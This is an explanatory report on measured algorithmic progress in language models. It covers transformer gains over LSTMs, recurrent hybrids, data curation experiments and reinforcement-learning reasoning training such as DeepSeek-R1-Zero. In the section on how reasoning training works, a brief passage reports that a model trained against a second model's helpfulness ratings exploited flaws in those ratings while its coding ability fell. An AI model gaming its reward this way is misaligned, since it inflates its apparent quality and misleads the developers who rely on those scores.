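These results support parts of both views about near-term progress. As developers enlarged the transformer, its advantage over the LSTM grew from about 77 times at 2017 compute to at least 352 times by 2023, without another invention. A forecaster in 2018 could have counted that growth as a known next step, but a forecaster in 2016 who extrapolated from improvements to LSTMs would have missed most of the gain, because the transformer was unpublished. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress may again depend on fundamentally new architectures, but their history contains only one such transition, which is too few to estimate how often another might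 come.

Their results also show that the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. When transformers with mixture of experts are trained with more and more compute, their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63 per cent a year. The same models stay twice as efficient as transformers without experts, on the team's assumption that the gain from experts does not change with scale. Someone who extends the LSTM trend would predict continuing algorithmic progress even if researchers had stopped finding improvements.

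Mixture of experts may be the exception to the finding that later refinements added little. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 commentary from the research organisation Forethought, argues that the factor of 2 is too low and that this gain also grows with compute. It cites estimates of 7 at 10²² operations and 20 at 10²⁰. These disagree widely, because a gain that grows with compute should be smaller at 10²⁰. If the true value at 2023 compute were 7, the total gain would be about 11,800 and the transformer's share would fall from 72 to 63 per cent. More of the gain would then come from an idea that developers had known since 2017 but took years to adopt in large models.

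### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The largest training runs in the study used on the order of 10¹⁷ operations. The 2023 figures extend the fitted curves to about 100,000 times as much compute, which magnifies the effect of small errors in the exponents. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25 per cent in each direction, keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. An earlier version of the paper reported 6,930, which is still the figure in the conference abstract, so revision alone has halved the estimate. The ranking is more stable than the total, and the transformer and the better balance of size and data account for most of the gain in all of these tests.

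The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and have published very little on scaling LSTMs. The team tuned the LSTM's learning rate as carefully as the transformer's, but took most of its other settings from a 2017 study. One of these settings passed corrections back through only 32 tokens at a time, although each training text had 128. Better settings might improve the LSTM's exponent. Similarly, researchers long considered plain gradient descent much worse than Adam for transformers, until a recent study found settings that nearly closed the gap.

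Short training texts could bias the comparison in the other direction. Attention can look up a specific token from far back, but this helps little in a text of 128 tokens. The team expects the benefit of rotary positions to depend on text length as well.

The two transformers improve at nearly the same rate, but the difference between their exponents, 0.093 and 0.089, is larger than the statistical error of the fits. If the difference is real and persists, the formula above implies that the refinements are worth about 1.8 times as much at 2023 compute as at 10¹⁶ operations. Their contribution would still be small compared with the transformer's.

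Other work partly supports the main result. Droppo and Elibol found in 2021 that transformers also improve faster than LSTMs at modelling speech. Two earlier estimates of the transformer's gain at roughly 2017 levels of compute, one of 60 and one of 20 to 50, are close to the 77 found here. None of this work tests the extrapolation to 2023. The study also stops in that year, so it excludes reasoning training and nearly all the hybrid designs that developers have released since.

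### Effects that the loss hides

Gundlach and colleagues compare designs by loss, which averages over every kind of text, so two models with the same loss can have different abilities. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) instead tests designs on artificial tasks that each require one skill. In one task, the model reads a jumbled list of links between points and must name the point a given number of steps from a starting point, without writing down the intermediate steps. The number of steps it can handle measures what Allen-Zhu calls reasoning depth.

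Allen-Zhu used the tasks to study a small addition called a Canon layer. In an ordinary transformer, information moves between tokens only through attention, even when the tokens are neighbours. A Canon layer adds to each token's vector a learned weighted sum of the vectors in a four-token window, which requires little extra computation. In his tests it increased the reasoning depth of transformers by 200 to 400 per cent and their reasoning breadth, the number of dependencies they could handle together, by 30 per cent.

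The same addition explained much of the difference among recurrent designs. A simple form of linear attention could follow only one step. With Canon layers it could follow four, and it surpassed Mamba2, a more elaborate recurrent design. Mamba2 already contains a similar operation over neighbouring tokens, and when Allen-Zhu removed that operation, Mamba2 fell to the level of the simple design. Some of the variety in published recurrent layers may therefore matter less than their names suggest, because much of their performance comes from one small part they share.

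Allen-Zhu turned to artificial tasks because ordinary comparisons at university scale are noisy. When he trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, changing only the random starting weights or the order of the data could shift benchmark scores by 2 to 4 percentage points. Many claimed improvements are no larger. All of his models also failed a simple two-step problem, working out one person's birth year from another's, so that test could not separate good designs from bad ones. He reports that preliminary results with up to 8 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens agree with those from the artificial tasks, though he invented the layer being tested.

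Performance on long texts is a more practical example of what the loss can fail to measure. In *Cracks in the Foundation*, Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026) trained 26 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on the same 140 billion tokens, then trained each on another 10 billion tokens to extend the length of text it could handle. The models differed in four choices found in the Llama, Qwen or Olmo families: grouped-query attention, sliding windows, shorter texts during pretraining, and extra rescaling of queries and keys. On a test with texts of about 32,000 tokens, the best model scored 56.4 and the worst 29.9.

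Most of these choices do little harm alone. Sliding windows lowered the score by 1.1 points in a model without grouped-query attention, but by an average of 9 points in models with it. The number of the four choices a model contains explains about two thirds of the variation in scores. Pretraining loss explains less than a third, and a set of standard short benchmarks explains 17 per cent. More training did not remove the differences. The worst design scored lower after 50 billion tokens of extra training on long texts than the Llama 3 design did after 1 billion.

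Bertsch and colleagues found that several small drawbacks together do more damage than their separate effects predict, while Gundlach and colleagues found that several improvements together achieve less than their separate effects predict. Both results count against forecasts that add up the effects of individual techniques. They also make it harder to call every combination of published parts a predictable next step. A forecaster could have known about grouped-query attention and sliding windows separately without knowing how badly they could interact, and Bertsch and colleagues needed more than 170,000 GPU-hours to find out.

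### Recurrent hybrids against full attention

Several teams have tested the most prominent design change of 2025 and 2026, the replacement of most attention layers with recurrent ones. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), an early test by Moonshot AI, compared a hybrid model that uses 3 billion of its 48 billion parameters per token with a model that had latent attention in every layer. It reports that, with an identical training recipe, the hybrid did better on every task tested, reduced the key-value cache by up to 75 per cent and produced text up to six times as fast with a million tokens of context. These are the developers' claims about their own design, but Moonshot later used it in Kimi K3, which suggests that the company believed them.

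*Every Attention Matters* (2025), which describes the Ring-linear models, also favours hybrids. It fitted curves of loss against training compute and found that hybrids consistently did better than full attention. The larger Ring-linear model has seven linear-attention layers for each full-attention layer and the smaller has four, because the higher ratio worked well with large compute budgets. The paper also reports that models with only linear attention were worse at retrieving information.

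The most informative comparison comes from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that publishes its training data and code. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced the sliding-window layers in the institute's 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model with Gated DeltaNet layers, which gave the model three recurrent layers for each attention layer. They kept the pretraining nearly the same and trained on up to 6 trillion tokens. The hybrid reached the same loss as Olmo 3 with 35 per cent fewer tokens, and the same score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, with 49 per cent fewer. Since the two models use about the same compute per token, these reductions correspond to compute-equivalent gains of about 1.5 and 2.

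Merrill and colleagues also compared the designs at seven sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, with identical data and optimizer settings. They described the loss as

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and E is the unavoidable loss. They could not distinguish the exponents of the hybrid and the transformer statistically. With both exponents set to 0.22, the coefficient B was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, and the confidence intervals did not overlap. This difference of 12 per cent is worth more than it seems. To make the last term equal in both models, the transformer needs (94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22) times as much data, or about 1.8 times.

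On this evidence, the hybrid is more like the refinements that Gundlach and colleagues tested than like the original move to the transformer. It gives a useful saving, by a factor that stays roughly constant with scale. Merrill and colleagues project that its savings in tokens will rise from 1.3 times at 1 billion parameters to 1.9 times at 70 billion, but that rise depends on fitting a separate exponent to each architecture's curve, and the data do not show that the exponents differ. At 10²² operations, the hybrid's projected loss is 0.04 lower than the transformer's, with a confidence interval for the difference that includes zero. When they used the transformer's curve to predict the loss of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the error was about 0.03, nearly as large as that projected difference.

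Benchmark results were more mixed. After pretraining, the hybrid was better at mathematics and multiple-choice questions but worse at code and general questions. After a further stage of training, it led in all the main categories, though that stage used slightly different data and twice the batch size. On a test with 64,000-token texts, it scored 85.0 to Olmo 3's 70.9. Much of that lead came from removing rotary position embeddings before training on long texts. With Olmo 3's method of adapting to long texts, the hybrid scored 76.9. The baseline may also have been weak, since Bertsch and colleagues found that Olmo 3's design adapts to long texts less readily than Llama 3's.

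Merrill and colleagues prove, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, that a hybrid can solve some problems that neither attention nor recurrent layers can solve alone. This is a theoretical reason to expect hybrids to be more capable as well as more efficient. Attention is good at looking up stored items, while suitable recurrent layers are good at tracking something that changes step by step, such as the value of a variable in a program. In small experiments, a hybrid remained nearly perfect at tracking a changing pointer and then looking up the item it pointed to, while the transformer and the purely recurrent model got worse as the task became harder. The hybrid needed a version of Gated DeltaNet whose update rule can reverse the sign of stored information. Without it, accuracy on the longest problems fell to 57 per cent. The Gated DeltaNet layers in Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5 lack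 this feature.

*A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) proves that adding linear-attention layers can bring only marginal gains over full attention, even when their number grows exponentially relative to the full-attention layers. Such results apply to particular formal problems and versions of the layers, so both theorems can hold, but neither establishes how a hybrid will perform on ordinary language.

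All these comparisons involve models much smaller than the largest hybrids in use. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) describes versions of Qwen3.5 with up to 397 billion parameters that have the same three-to-one pattern as Olmo Hybrid. Their release shows that the design works at that size, but measuring how much it contributed to their performance would require full-attention models that are otherwise the same.

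The hybrids also fit the idea of a known next step fairly well. DeltaNet dates from 2021, and by 2024 researchers had trained large models that mixed recurrence with attention. A forecaster at the start of 2025 could have named the approach, but would have been less confident that it would work, since MiniMax tried a recurrent hybrid that year and gave it up.

### Replacing attention in a trained model

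Developers can also replace some of the attention layers in a finished model, keep most of the other weights and train the result briefly to recover the lost ability. *On-Policy Attention Linearization* (2026) applies this method to Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and Xiaomi's MiMo-7B. Each converted model keeps one full-attention layer in four, uses recurrent layers for the rest and learns from the original model. The developers report that memory for a text of 128,000 tokens falls to about a quarter, as expected when three quarters of the layers stop storing keys and values. They measure the additional training in units of 100 million tokens, whereas pretraining takes trillions.

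Other developers have made similar claims. Nvidia said in 2025 that its Jet-Nemotron model was fast and matched the accuracy of comparable full-attention models. To build it, Nvidia kept the trained feed-forward layers of an existing model and replaced most of the attention. The start-up Manifest AI replaced every attention layer in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and claimed that the resulting model, Brumby, performed about as well as the original.

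If these claims hold up, much of what a model learns does not depend on the attention design it was trained with. The feed-forward layers contain most of the parameters, and they remain useful after the layers around them change. Two models with different attention designs may then be more similar than you would expect from their configuration files, and a developer who wants a newer design may not have to repeat pretraining.

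The conversions do not show that the designs are fully interchangeable. Each began with a model that had already learned with full attention, so none can show that the replacement would have learned as much if trained from scratch. Most also keep some full-attention layers, which can perform the exact lookups that are difficult for recurrent layers. Olmo Hybrid is better evidence on learning from scratch because it had its recurrent layers throughout pretraining.

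## Experiments that change the training data and keep the architecture

Gundlach and colleagues did not vary the training data, and they took their factor of about 3 for better data from other studies. Some researchers think data has contributed much more. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that data accounts for a large part of what forecasters call algorithmic progress. His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which performs far better than Meta's older Llama 2 although he considers their architectures and training setups practically identical. He credits Qwen3's training text, which is more plentiful and much closer to benchmark tasks. Millidge admits that he offers little detailed evidence, and the two models' training text differs in amount as well as quality. He proposed testing the claim properly by training old and new architectures on old and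 new data with the same compute.

### Crossing seven recipes with seven text collections

Two researchers ran such a test in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public text collection, or corpus, and one published recipe (architecture, optimizer and settings). The recipes run from GPT-2 to the Allen Institute's OLMo 2. The oldest corpus, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, was heavily filtered from far larger web crawls.

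They trained all 49 combinations once, using 3.16 × 10¹⁸ operations each. To express improvements as compute-equivalent gains over the 2019 versions, they also trained models at five budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ operations, at least three times each. By the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the largest budget is enough to train a model of about 300 million parameters on 6 billion tokens. All models used the same tokenizer and context length. They scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests.

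| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain per year | Gain over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe only | 1.24 | 3.7 |
| Data only | 1.51 | 12.0 |
| Both | 1.57 | about 15 |

The last figure is the annual gain raised to the sixth power. It is much lower than 44, the product of 3.7 and 12.0, so the two gains overlap. Adding the 2025 recipe to a model that already has the 2025 data multiplies the gain by only about 1.25, while adding the data after the recipe multiplies it by about 4. Measured in logarithms, data therefore accounts for 92 per cent of the joint gain if it is added first and slightly more than half, 52 per cent, if it is added second.

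The researchers describe the two gains as mostly independent, because adding a fixed effect for each recipe to a fixed effect for each corpus explains 88 per cent of the variation in scores across the grid. That fit averages over all 49 combinations, so the newest one could still score lower than the fit predicts. The recipe figures are less certain than the data figures, because the researchers tuned mainly the learning rate and only OLMo 2 came with published settings for models this small.

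### How developers improve a corpus

Two years earlier, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) had measured the steps of data preparation separately in *DataComp-LM*. They fixed a standard transformer and its training recipe at each of several sizes, then ran 416 experiments on text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Their main score averages 22 tests, where 0 means guessing and 100 means perfect answers.

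The first step is to extract the text from a page's code, leaving out menus and advertisements. Many older corpora used the plain text that Common Crawl supplies. Switching to a better extraction program raised the score of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 20.7 to at least 24.1. Simple rules then discard spam and other obvious junk.

Next, developers remove duplicates, which waste computation and make a model more likely to memorise passages. One method compares short fingerprints of documents, and another keeps a compact record of passages that have already appeared. The choice hardly mattered in these experiments, where the scores were within 0.2 points of each other. Removing duplicates takes more work as the corpus grows. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025), a follow-up that uses the same data, found that the share of duplicates rises with the number of documents.

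Filtering for quality made a larger difference. Li and colleagues trained a small classifier on about 400,000 documents, half good examples and half random web pages, then kept the tenth of the corpus that most resembled the good examples. When the good examples came from Wikipedia, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 35.7. When they were answers to instructions and popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, it scored 41.0. Keeping a fifth of the pages instead of a tenth lowered the second score to 38.7.

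Developers also choose how much of the training data comes from each source, and sources that improve one corpus can make a better one worse. Replacing a third of C4, an older web corpus, with Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, code and Stack Exchange answers raised the score by 2.2 points, but the same replacement in the newly filtered corpus lowered its score by 1.2 points.

Finally, developers can use other models to rewrite web pages or to generate new text, such as worked mathematics problems. In a related technique, distillation, a smaller model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger one. In Epoch AI's example, DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of its teacher's abilities with about 3 per cent of the compute used to train the teacher. That 3 per cent excludes training the teacher, which has to happen first. Neither Li and colleagues nor the crossing experiment tested generated text, so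 their results don't cover a method that developers now use heavily.

Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the filtered corpus, with some added code and mathematics, and it scored 64 per cent on MMLU. Llama 3 8B scored 66 per cent with 6.6 times as much compute. Gundlach and colleagues put the efficiency gain claimed for the corpus at tenfold, and note that most older web corpora were within a factor of 3 of one another in training runs of 10²⁰ to 10²² operations. Part of the 6.6-fold difference in compute reflects the length of Meta's training run rather than the quality of the text, because Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, far more than is efficient for a model of its size.

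### Why scores on different corpora are hard to compare

The architecture experiments could measure progress by loss because every model predicted the same text. Loss also depends on how predictable that text is and how closely it resembles the training data, so it can't show which of two corpora is better. For example, in *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) trained the same 417-million-parameter Llama design on three corpora, for about 8 billion tokens each. Lower numbers are better, and the last two columns give the loss on the correct answers to a test.

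| Training corpus | The Pile | FineWeb-Edu | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 2.75 | 3.32 | 4.46 | 3.26 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.89 | 2.90 | 2.24 | 3.02 |
| C4 | 4.05 | 3.29 | 5.33 | 2.95 |

The models trained on The Pile and FineWeb-Edu each predict text like their own training data best. Training on C4 gives the best result on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, and the worst on MMLU.

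Scoring models on tests removes the need to choose a reference text, but the results depend on which tasks are chosen. In the crossing experiment, models trained on The Pile scored much worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText. The Pile draws on 22 sources, including patents, medical papers and computer code, which probably help little with simple English questions. A programming test might have put The Pile ahead. The twelvefold gain therefore measures progress in the abilities that OLMES tests, and a curator who selects pages resembling clear answers to questions will tend to do well on OLMES. Nobody measures how well models recall obscure forum posts from 2008, but Millidge expects that Llama 2 would still beat Qwen3 at it.

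This is a different problem from leaked test questions. When Li and colleagues removed passages that matched MMLU questions and retrained their model, its score rose slightly, from 51.8 to 52.7.

Because the measures differ, the twelvefold gain also can't be compared directly with the 3,360-fold gain in the architecture study. That study measured loss, and one of its co-authors says in *we run out of data in 2028-2031*, an online discussion of Millidge's essay, that the relationship between loss and performance on useful tasks is not well understood. Better data could improve performance on the tasks people care about while barely affecting the loss on a standard text.

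### From small models to the frontier

The crossing experiment's largest runs used less than a thousandth of the compute typical of notable models in 2023. The researchers suspect that data quality matters less for large models. A small model has little capacity, so learning from junk data leaves less room for useful information, but a large model may have room for both.

Large models also need more text than strict filtering leaves. Li and colleagues' filtered corpus contains 3.8 trillion tokens, so a run as long as Llama 3's would have to go through it about four times. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* reports that filtered text with repeats still produced better MMLU scores than a less filtered corpus. But dozens of passes over the same text do worse than a larger corpus of lower average quality, according to the paper on the crossing experiment. The best filter for a small run may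 therefore be too strict for a large one.

Other effects could make data matter more at scale. OpenWebText has enough text for a run on 6 billion tokens, so the experiment doesn't measure the benefit of newer corpora being larger. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10²² operations would need about 180 billion tokens, or 20 passes through OpenWebText. A modern corpus would then have an advantage in quantity as well as quality.

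The recipe's contribution could also grow. The researchers think newer recipes are valuable mainly because they keep very large runs from failing, a benefit that is hard to see in small runs. Even at this size, their version of the GPT-3 recipe became unstable on The Pile. Both contributions are likely to change with scale, so the ratio of 12.0 to 3.7 can't be applied to frontier models.

The evidence supports the ranking of corpora better than it supports the size of the gain. Li and colleagues compared ten ways of preparing data. Scores at 7 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.84 with scores at 400 million and 0.98 with scores at 2.8 billion. They did not test models larger than 7 billion parameters.

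The evidence for frontier models is indirect. Epoch AI points out that models improved over a year in which training compute grew little, and that better data explains this more easily than gains that depend on scale do. But it doubts that data explains all of the progress, because some studies tried to exclude distilled models and generated text and still found very fast progress.

### Shared data or shared design

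If data has such a large effect, models with different architectures should become similar when they learn from the same text. Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested this with more than 6,000 checkpoints (copies of models saved during training). They compared Llama-style transformers with recurrent Mamba models and found that models with the same data and training loss had similar losses on other tests. At about 420 million parameters, changing the architecture moved the average test loss by at most 0.16, while changing the corpus moved Llama's by up to 0.74. In one exception, Llama and Mamba differed by 0.46 on an easy science test after training on FineWeb-Edu, twice the difference between Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and on The Pile. Architecture can still determine how much compute a model needs to reach a given loss.

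*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) controlled the data even more tightly by training a transformer, a Mamba model and RWKV, another recurrent design, on the same passages in the same order. After the first 80 training steps, the probabilities that the models assigned to words correlated at 0.93 or higher across architectures. This is the clearest evidence that shared data can make different designs behave alike, but the models had only 130 to 169 million parameters and were trained only briefly. Word frequency, common word sequences and similarity in meaning to the surrounding text explain most of what such models predict, and two models could agree on all of these and still differ in reasoning.

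Commercial models also make similar mistakes, though the cause is harder to identify. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two of 71 models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. In a larger set of 349 open models, the rate was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance. Sharing an architecture raised agreement by 7.6 percentage points and sharing a developer by 6.6, with other measured factors held constant. More accurate models agreed more often, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

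Kim and colleagues include no measure of training data in their main analysis. Models with the same architecture or developer often share data too, so the 7.6 points can't be attributed to design alone. Some agreement may also come from the test questions rather than from design or data. One wrong option may be more plausible than the rest, and if the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer will count as sharing an error. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) found that the largest shared pattern among 24 models, beyond overall skill, was a preference for certain answer letters, and that this pattern depended on one small model.

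Forecasts of real events raise the same difficulty. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions, and lists overlapping data, similar training on human feedback and similar architecture as possible causes. But the study defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who answered 50 per cent to every question would have perfectly correlated errors even if they had learned from different sources.

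Other researchers compare models' internal representations, the lists of numbers a model computes for each input. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds that these representations converge as models improve, because the models are all learning about the same world. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that larger networks get higher similarity scores for purely statistical reasons. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent global convergence disappeared, but the same inputs still tended to be close neighbours in different models.

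Studies disagree about how similar untrained networks are, which is the baseline for such comparisons. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that untrained networks were more alike than trained ones on a common measure of similarity (0.864 against 0.612), which suggests that much of the similarity comes from the networks' design. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) used a different measure and found almost no similarity between untrained networks. It also notes that nobody can obtain large models with fully independent training data, so separating the effect of shared text from that of a shared world remains an open problem.

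### Whether better data is a known next step

Developers were already filtering text and removing duplicates in 2019, so nearly all the data gain in the crossing experiment came from extending known techniques. A forecaster that year could have predicted that filtering would improve without knowing which filter would work. Li and colleagues found that ranking pages by the links to them gave a worse corpus than their baseline, and that human judgements of quality were of little use. The best filter they tried was a simple classifier trained on an unusual choice of good examples.

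Searching for such a filter takes less compute than searching for an architecture, because small trials predicted the ranking of corpora fairly well. A developer can test many candidates and expect some to succeed, which makes steady progress more likely even if nobody knows in advance which method will work. However, most of the corpora in the crossing experiment come from the same web archive, and repeatedly filtering a fixed archive must eventually bring smaller gains.

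Companies therefore pay for new material. Millidge put the annual revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, two firms that supply training data, at around $1 billion each, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data. They pay experts to write questions and model answers, and programmers to build copies of websites and other software for AI to practise on. Millidge takes this as a reason to expect slower progress towards general intelligence, since a system that learned as people do would not need exhaustive examples of every skill. A participant in the online discussion replies that companies could keep identifying missing skills and buying data for them, with AI increasingly doing this work, until AI had automated most jobs. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) also concludes that the need for data would slow very rapid progress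 but not stop it.

Buying data for one skill after another is a known method, but its results depend on which skills companies choose and how well each purchase works. Developers publish little about their training data, so an outside forecaster may learn of a successful purchase only when a new model is suddenly better at that skill.

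## Experiments that add reinforcement learning to an existing model

The controlled experiments on training data covered only pretraining. Since OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, developers have also made large gains by applying reinforcement learning to pretrained models, using problems whose answers a program can check. The architecture stays the same, so comparing a model before and after this stage shows how much a training method can add.

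### How reasoning training works

Each round starts with a batch of competition mathematics problems with known answers, programming tasks with tests, or similar questions that can be checked. The model writes several answers to each question. They differ because the software picks each token partly at random, so some may be right and others wrong. A checking program compares each final answer with the correct one, or runs the code against the tests, and assigns a reward, typically 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. The optimizer then adjusts the weights to make the tokens of the correct answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely. The next round uses the adjusted model.

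A common way to set the size of each adjustment is group relative policy optimization, which DeepSeek developed. It scores each answer against the others written for the same question:

A = (r − mean)/standard deviation,

where r is the answer's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. Suppose 2 of 8 answers are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one answer is correct, it scores +2.65, so a rare success has a stronger effect than a routine one. If all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

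An older method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network of about the same size to predict how well an answer will turn out, and uses that prediction as the baseline. Using the group's average instead saves the memory and computation the second network needs. Both methods limit how much one round can change a token's probability. DeepSeek also adds a small penalty when the model differs too much from a reference copy of itself.

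The checker tests only the result, so nobody has to write out the reasoning. Every token in a correct answer gets the same credit, including those in mistakes the model later corrected. If the model is right more often when it checks earlier steps, training makes such checks more common.

The method depends on a reliable checker. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training questions because a program could not easily judge them. When it used a second model to rate how helpful answers were, the ratings rose during training while performance on programming problems fell. The model being trained had learned to exploit flaws in the ratings.

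### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In an unusually clean demonstration published in January 2025, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the pretrained version of DeepSeek V3, without first training it on example solutions (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). The resulting model, R1-Zero, has the same architecture as V3-Base. In each training step, it wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps.

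During training, the model's share of correct answers on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. It reached 86.7 per cent when the model wrote several answers to each problem and DeepSeek counted the most common one. An early commentary, *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), gives 71.0 per cent instead of 77.9, so DeepSeek appears to have revised the figure since. The training took about 101,000 GPU-hours, which would cost about $202,000 to rent at $2 an hour. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts the compute used for this training at 3.75 per cent of pretraining compute.

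The next table compares R1-Zero with DeepSeek V3, the chat model DeepSeek made from the same base by more conventional post-training, and with R1, the finished product. All scores are percentages.

| Test | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024, a Chinese mathematics competition | 43.2 | 88.1 | 78.8 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming problems | 36.2 | 50.0 | 65.9 |
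| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 42.0 | 43.2 | 49.2 |
| Aider, code editing in several languages | 49.6 | 12.2 | 53.3 |
| IFEval, following format instructions | 86.1 | 46.6 | 83.3 |

R1-Zero improved most on the kinds of problem it was trained on. It was much worse than V3 at editing code and following instructions, and it sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer. DeepSeek fixed most of these weaknesses in R1 by adding example answers and further rounds of training.

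The base model's pretraining text also contained much mathematics and code, and some web pages included answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek removed about six million mathematical texts that shared phrases with test questions, but acknowledges that this method can't catch paraphrases. Memorised questions probably don't explain the score on CNMO 2024, because the base model's knowledge ends in July 2024, before that competition.

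Part of R1-Zero's gain comes from longer answers. During training, its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. At step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped. R1-Zero therefore has different weights from its base model and also uses more computation for each answer.

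Later models soon passed these scores. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (Toby Ord, 2025) reproduces a training chart from OpenAI's launch of o3 in April 2025. The score in that chart ends at about 88 per cent on a version of AIME. Such results are harder to interpret than R1-Zero's because outsiders don't know for certain which base model o3 started from.

### What the change was worth in pretraining compute

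Ho and Berg (2025), in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, converted benchmark scores into compute to compare reasoning training with other improvements. They took a family of models without reasoning training, such as OpenAI's GPT series, and fitted an S-shaped curve of benchmark score against pretraining compute. They used the curve to estimate how much compute such a model would need to match a reasoning model's score, then divided that amount by the compute of the reasoning model's likely predecessor. The ratio was about 9 for o1 and GPT-4o on a test of graduate-level science questions. Across three tests and several pairs of models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10.

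The reasoning models probably took less than 20 per cent more compute to train than their predecessors, but they take more compute to run. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its "extended thinking" mode multiplies that by another 10 to 20. Ho and Berg compared the model with and without this mode and attributed the gain about equally to reasoning training and to longer thinking. Since the two factors multiply, a total gain of 10 times means about 3 times from each, not counting the extra compute needed for every answer.

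The estimate is rough because Ho and Berg had few models to fit and had to guess which model each reasoning model came from. The GPT models also improved in ways other than compute, which would make the curve too steep and the estimated gain too low. Ho and Berg say the gain is plausibly larger than the transformer's, at least on these benchmarks. Gundlach and colleagues based their factor of 352 for the transformer on loss at 2023 compute, so which improvement ranks higher depends on the measure and the scale.

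The gain also varies between tasks. Among the benchmarks for which Epoch AI had scores for both kinds of model, about 10 per cent showed essentially no improvement. Models barely improved at creative writing or at guessing where a photograph was taken. Scores on most of the other benchmarks rose by more than 5 percentage points, but benchmarks tend to consist of questions whose answers are easy to check, and those questions are also the easiest to train on.

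### New abilities or more reliable ones

Reasoning training can reward only answers that the model already produces at least occasionally. It might therefore just make the model more reliable on problems it could already solve with luck, rather than teach it to solve new ones. If so, pretraining limits how much reasoning training can improve the model.

Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For example, a base model might solve each of two problems 1 per cent of the time, while a trained version solves one of them 90 per cent of the time and the other never. The trained model averages 45 per cent on a single attempt, against 1 per cent for the base model. But the base model does better with 256 attempts, because its chance of solving each problem at least once rises to 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92 per cent, while the trained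 model still solves only one of the two, or 50 per cent.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models trained with reinforcement learning to their base models on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models did better when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more problems than its trained version in 128 attempts. In another experiment, single-attempt accuracy on the training questions rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent during training, while the share of questions solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

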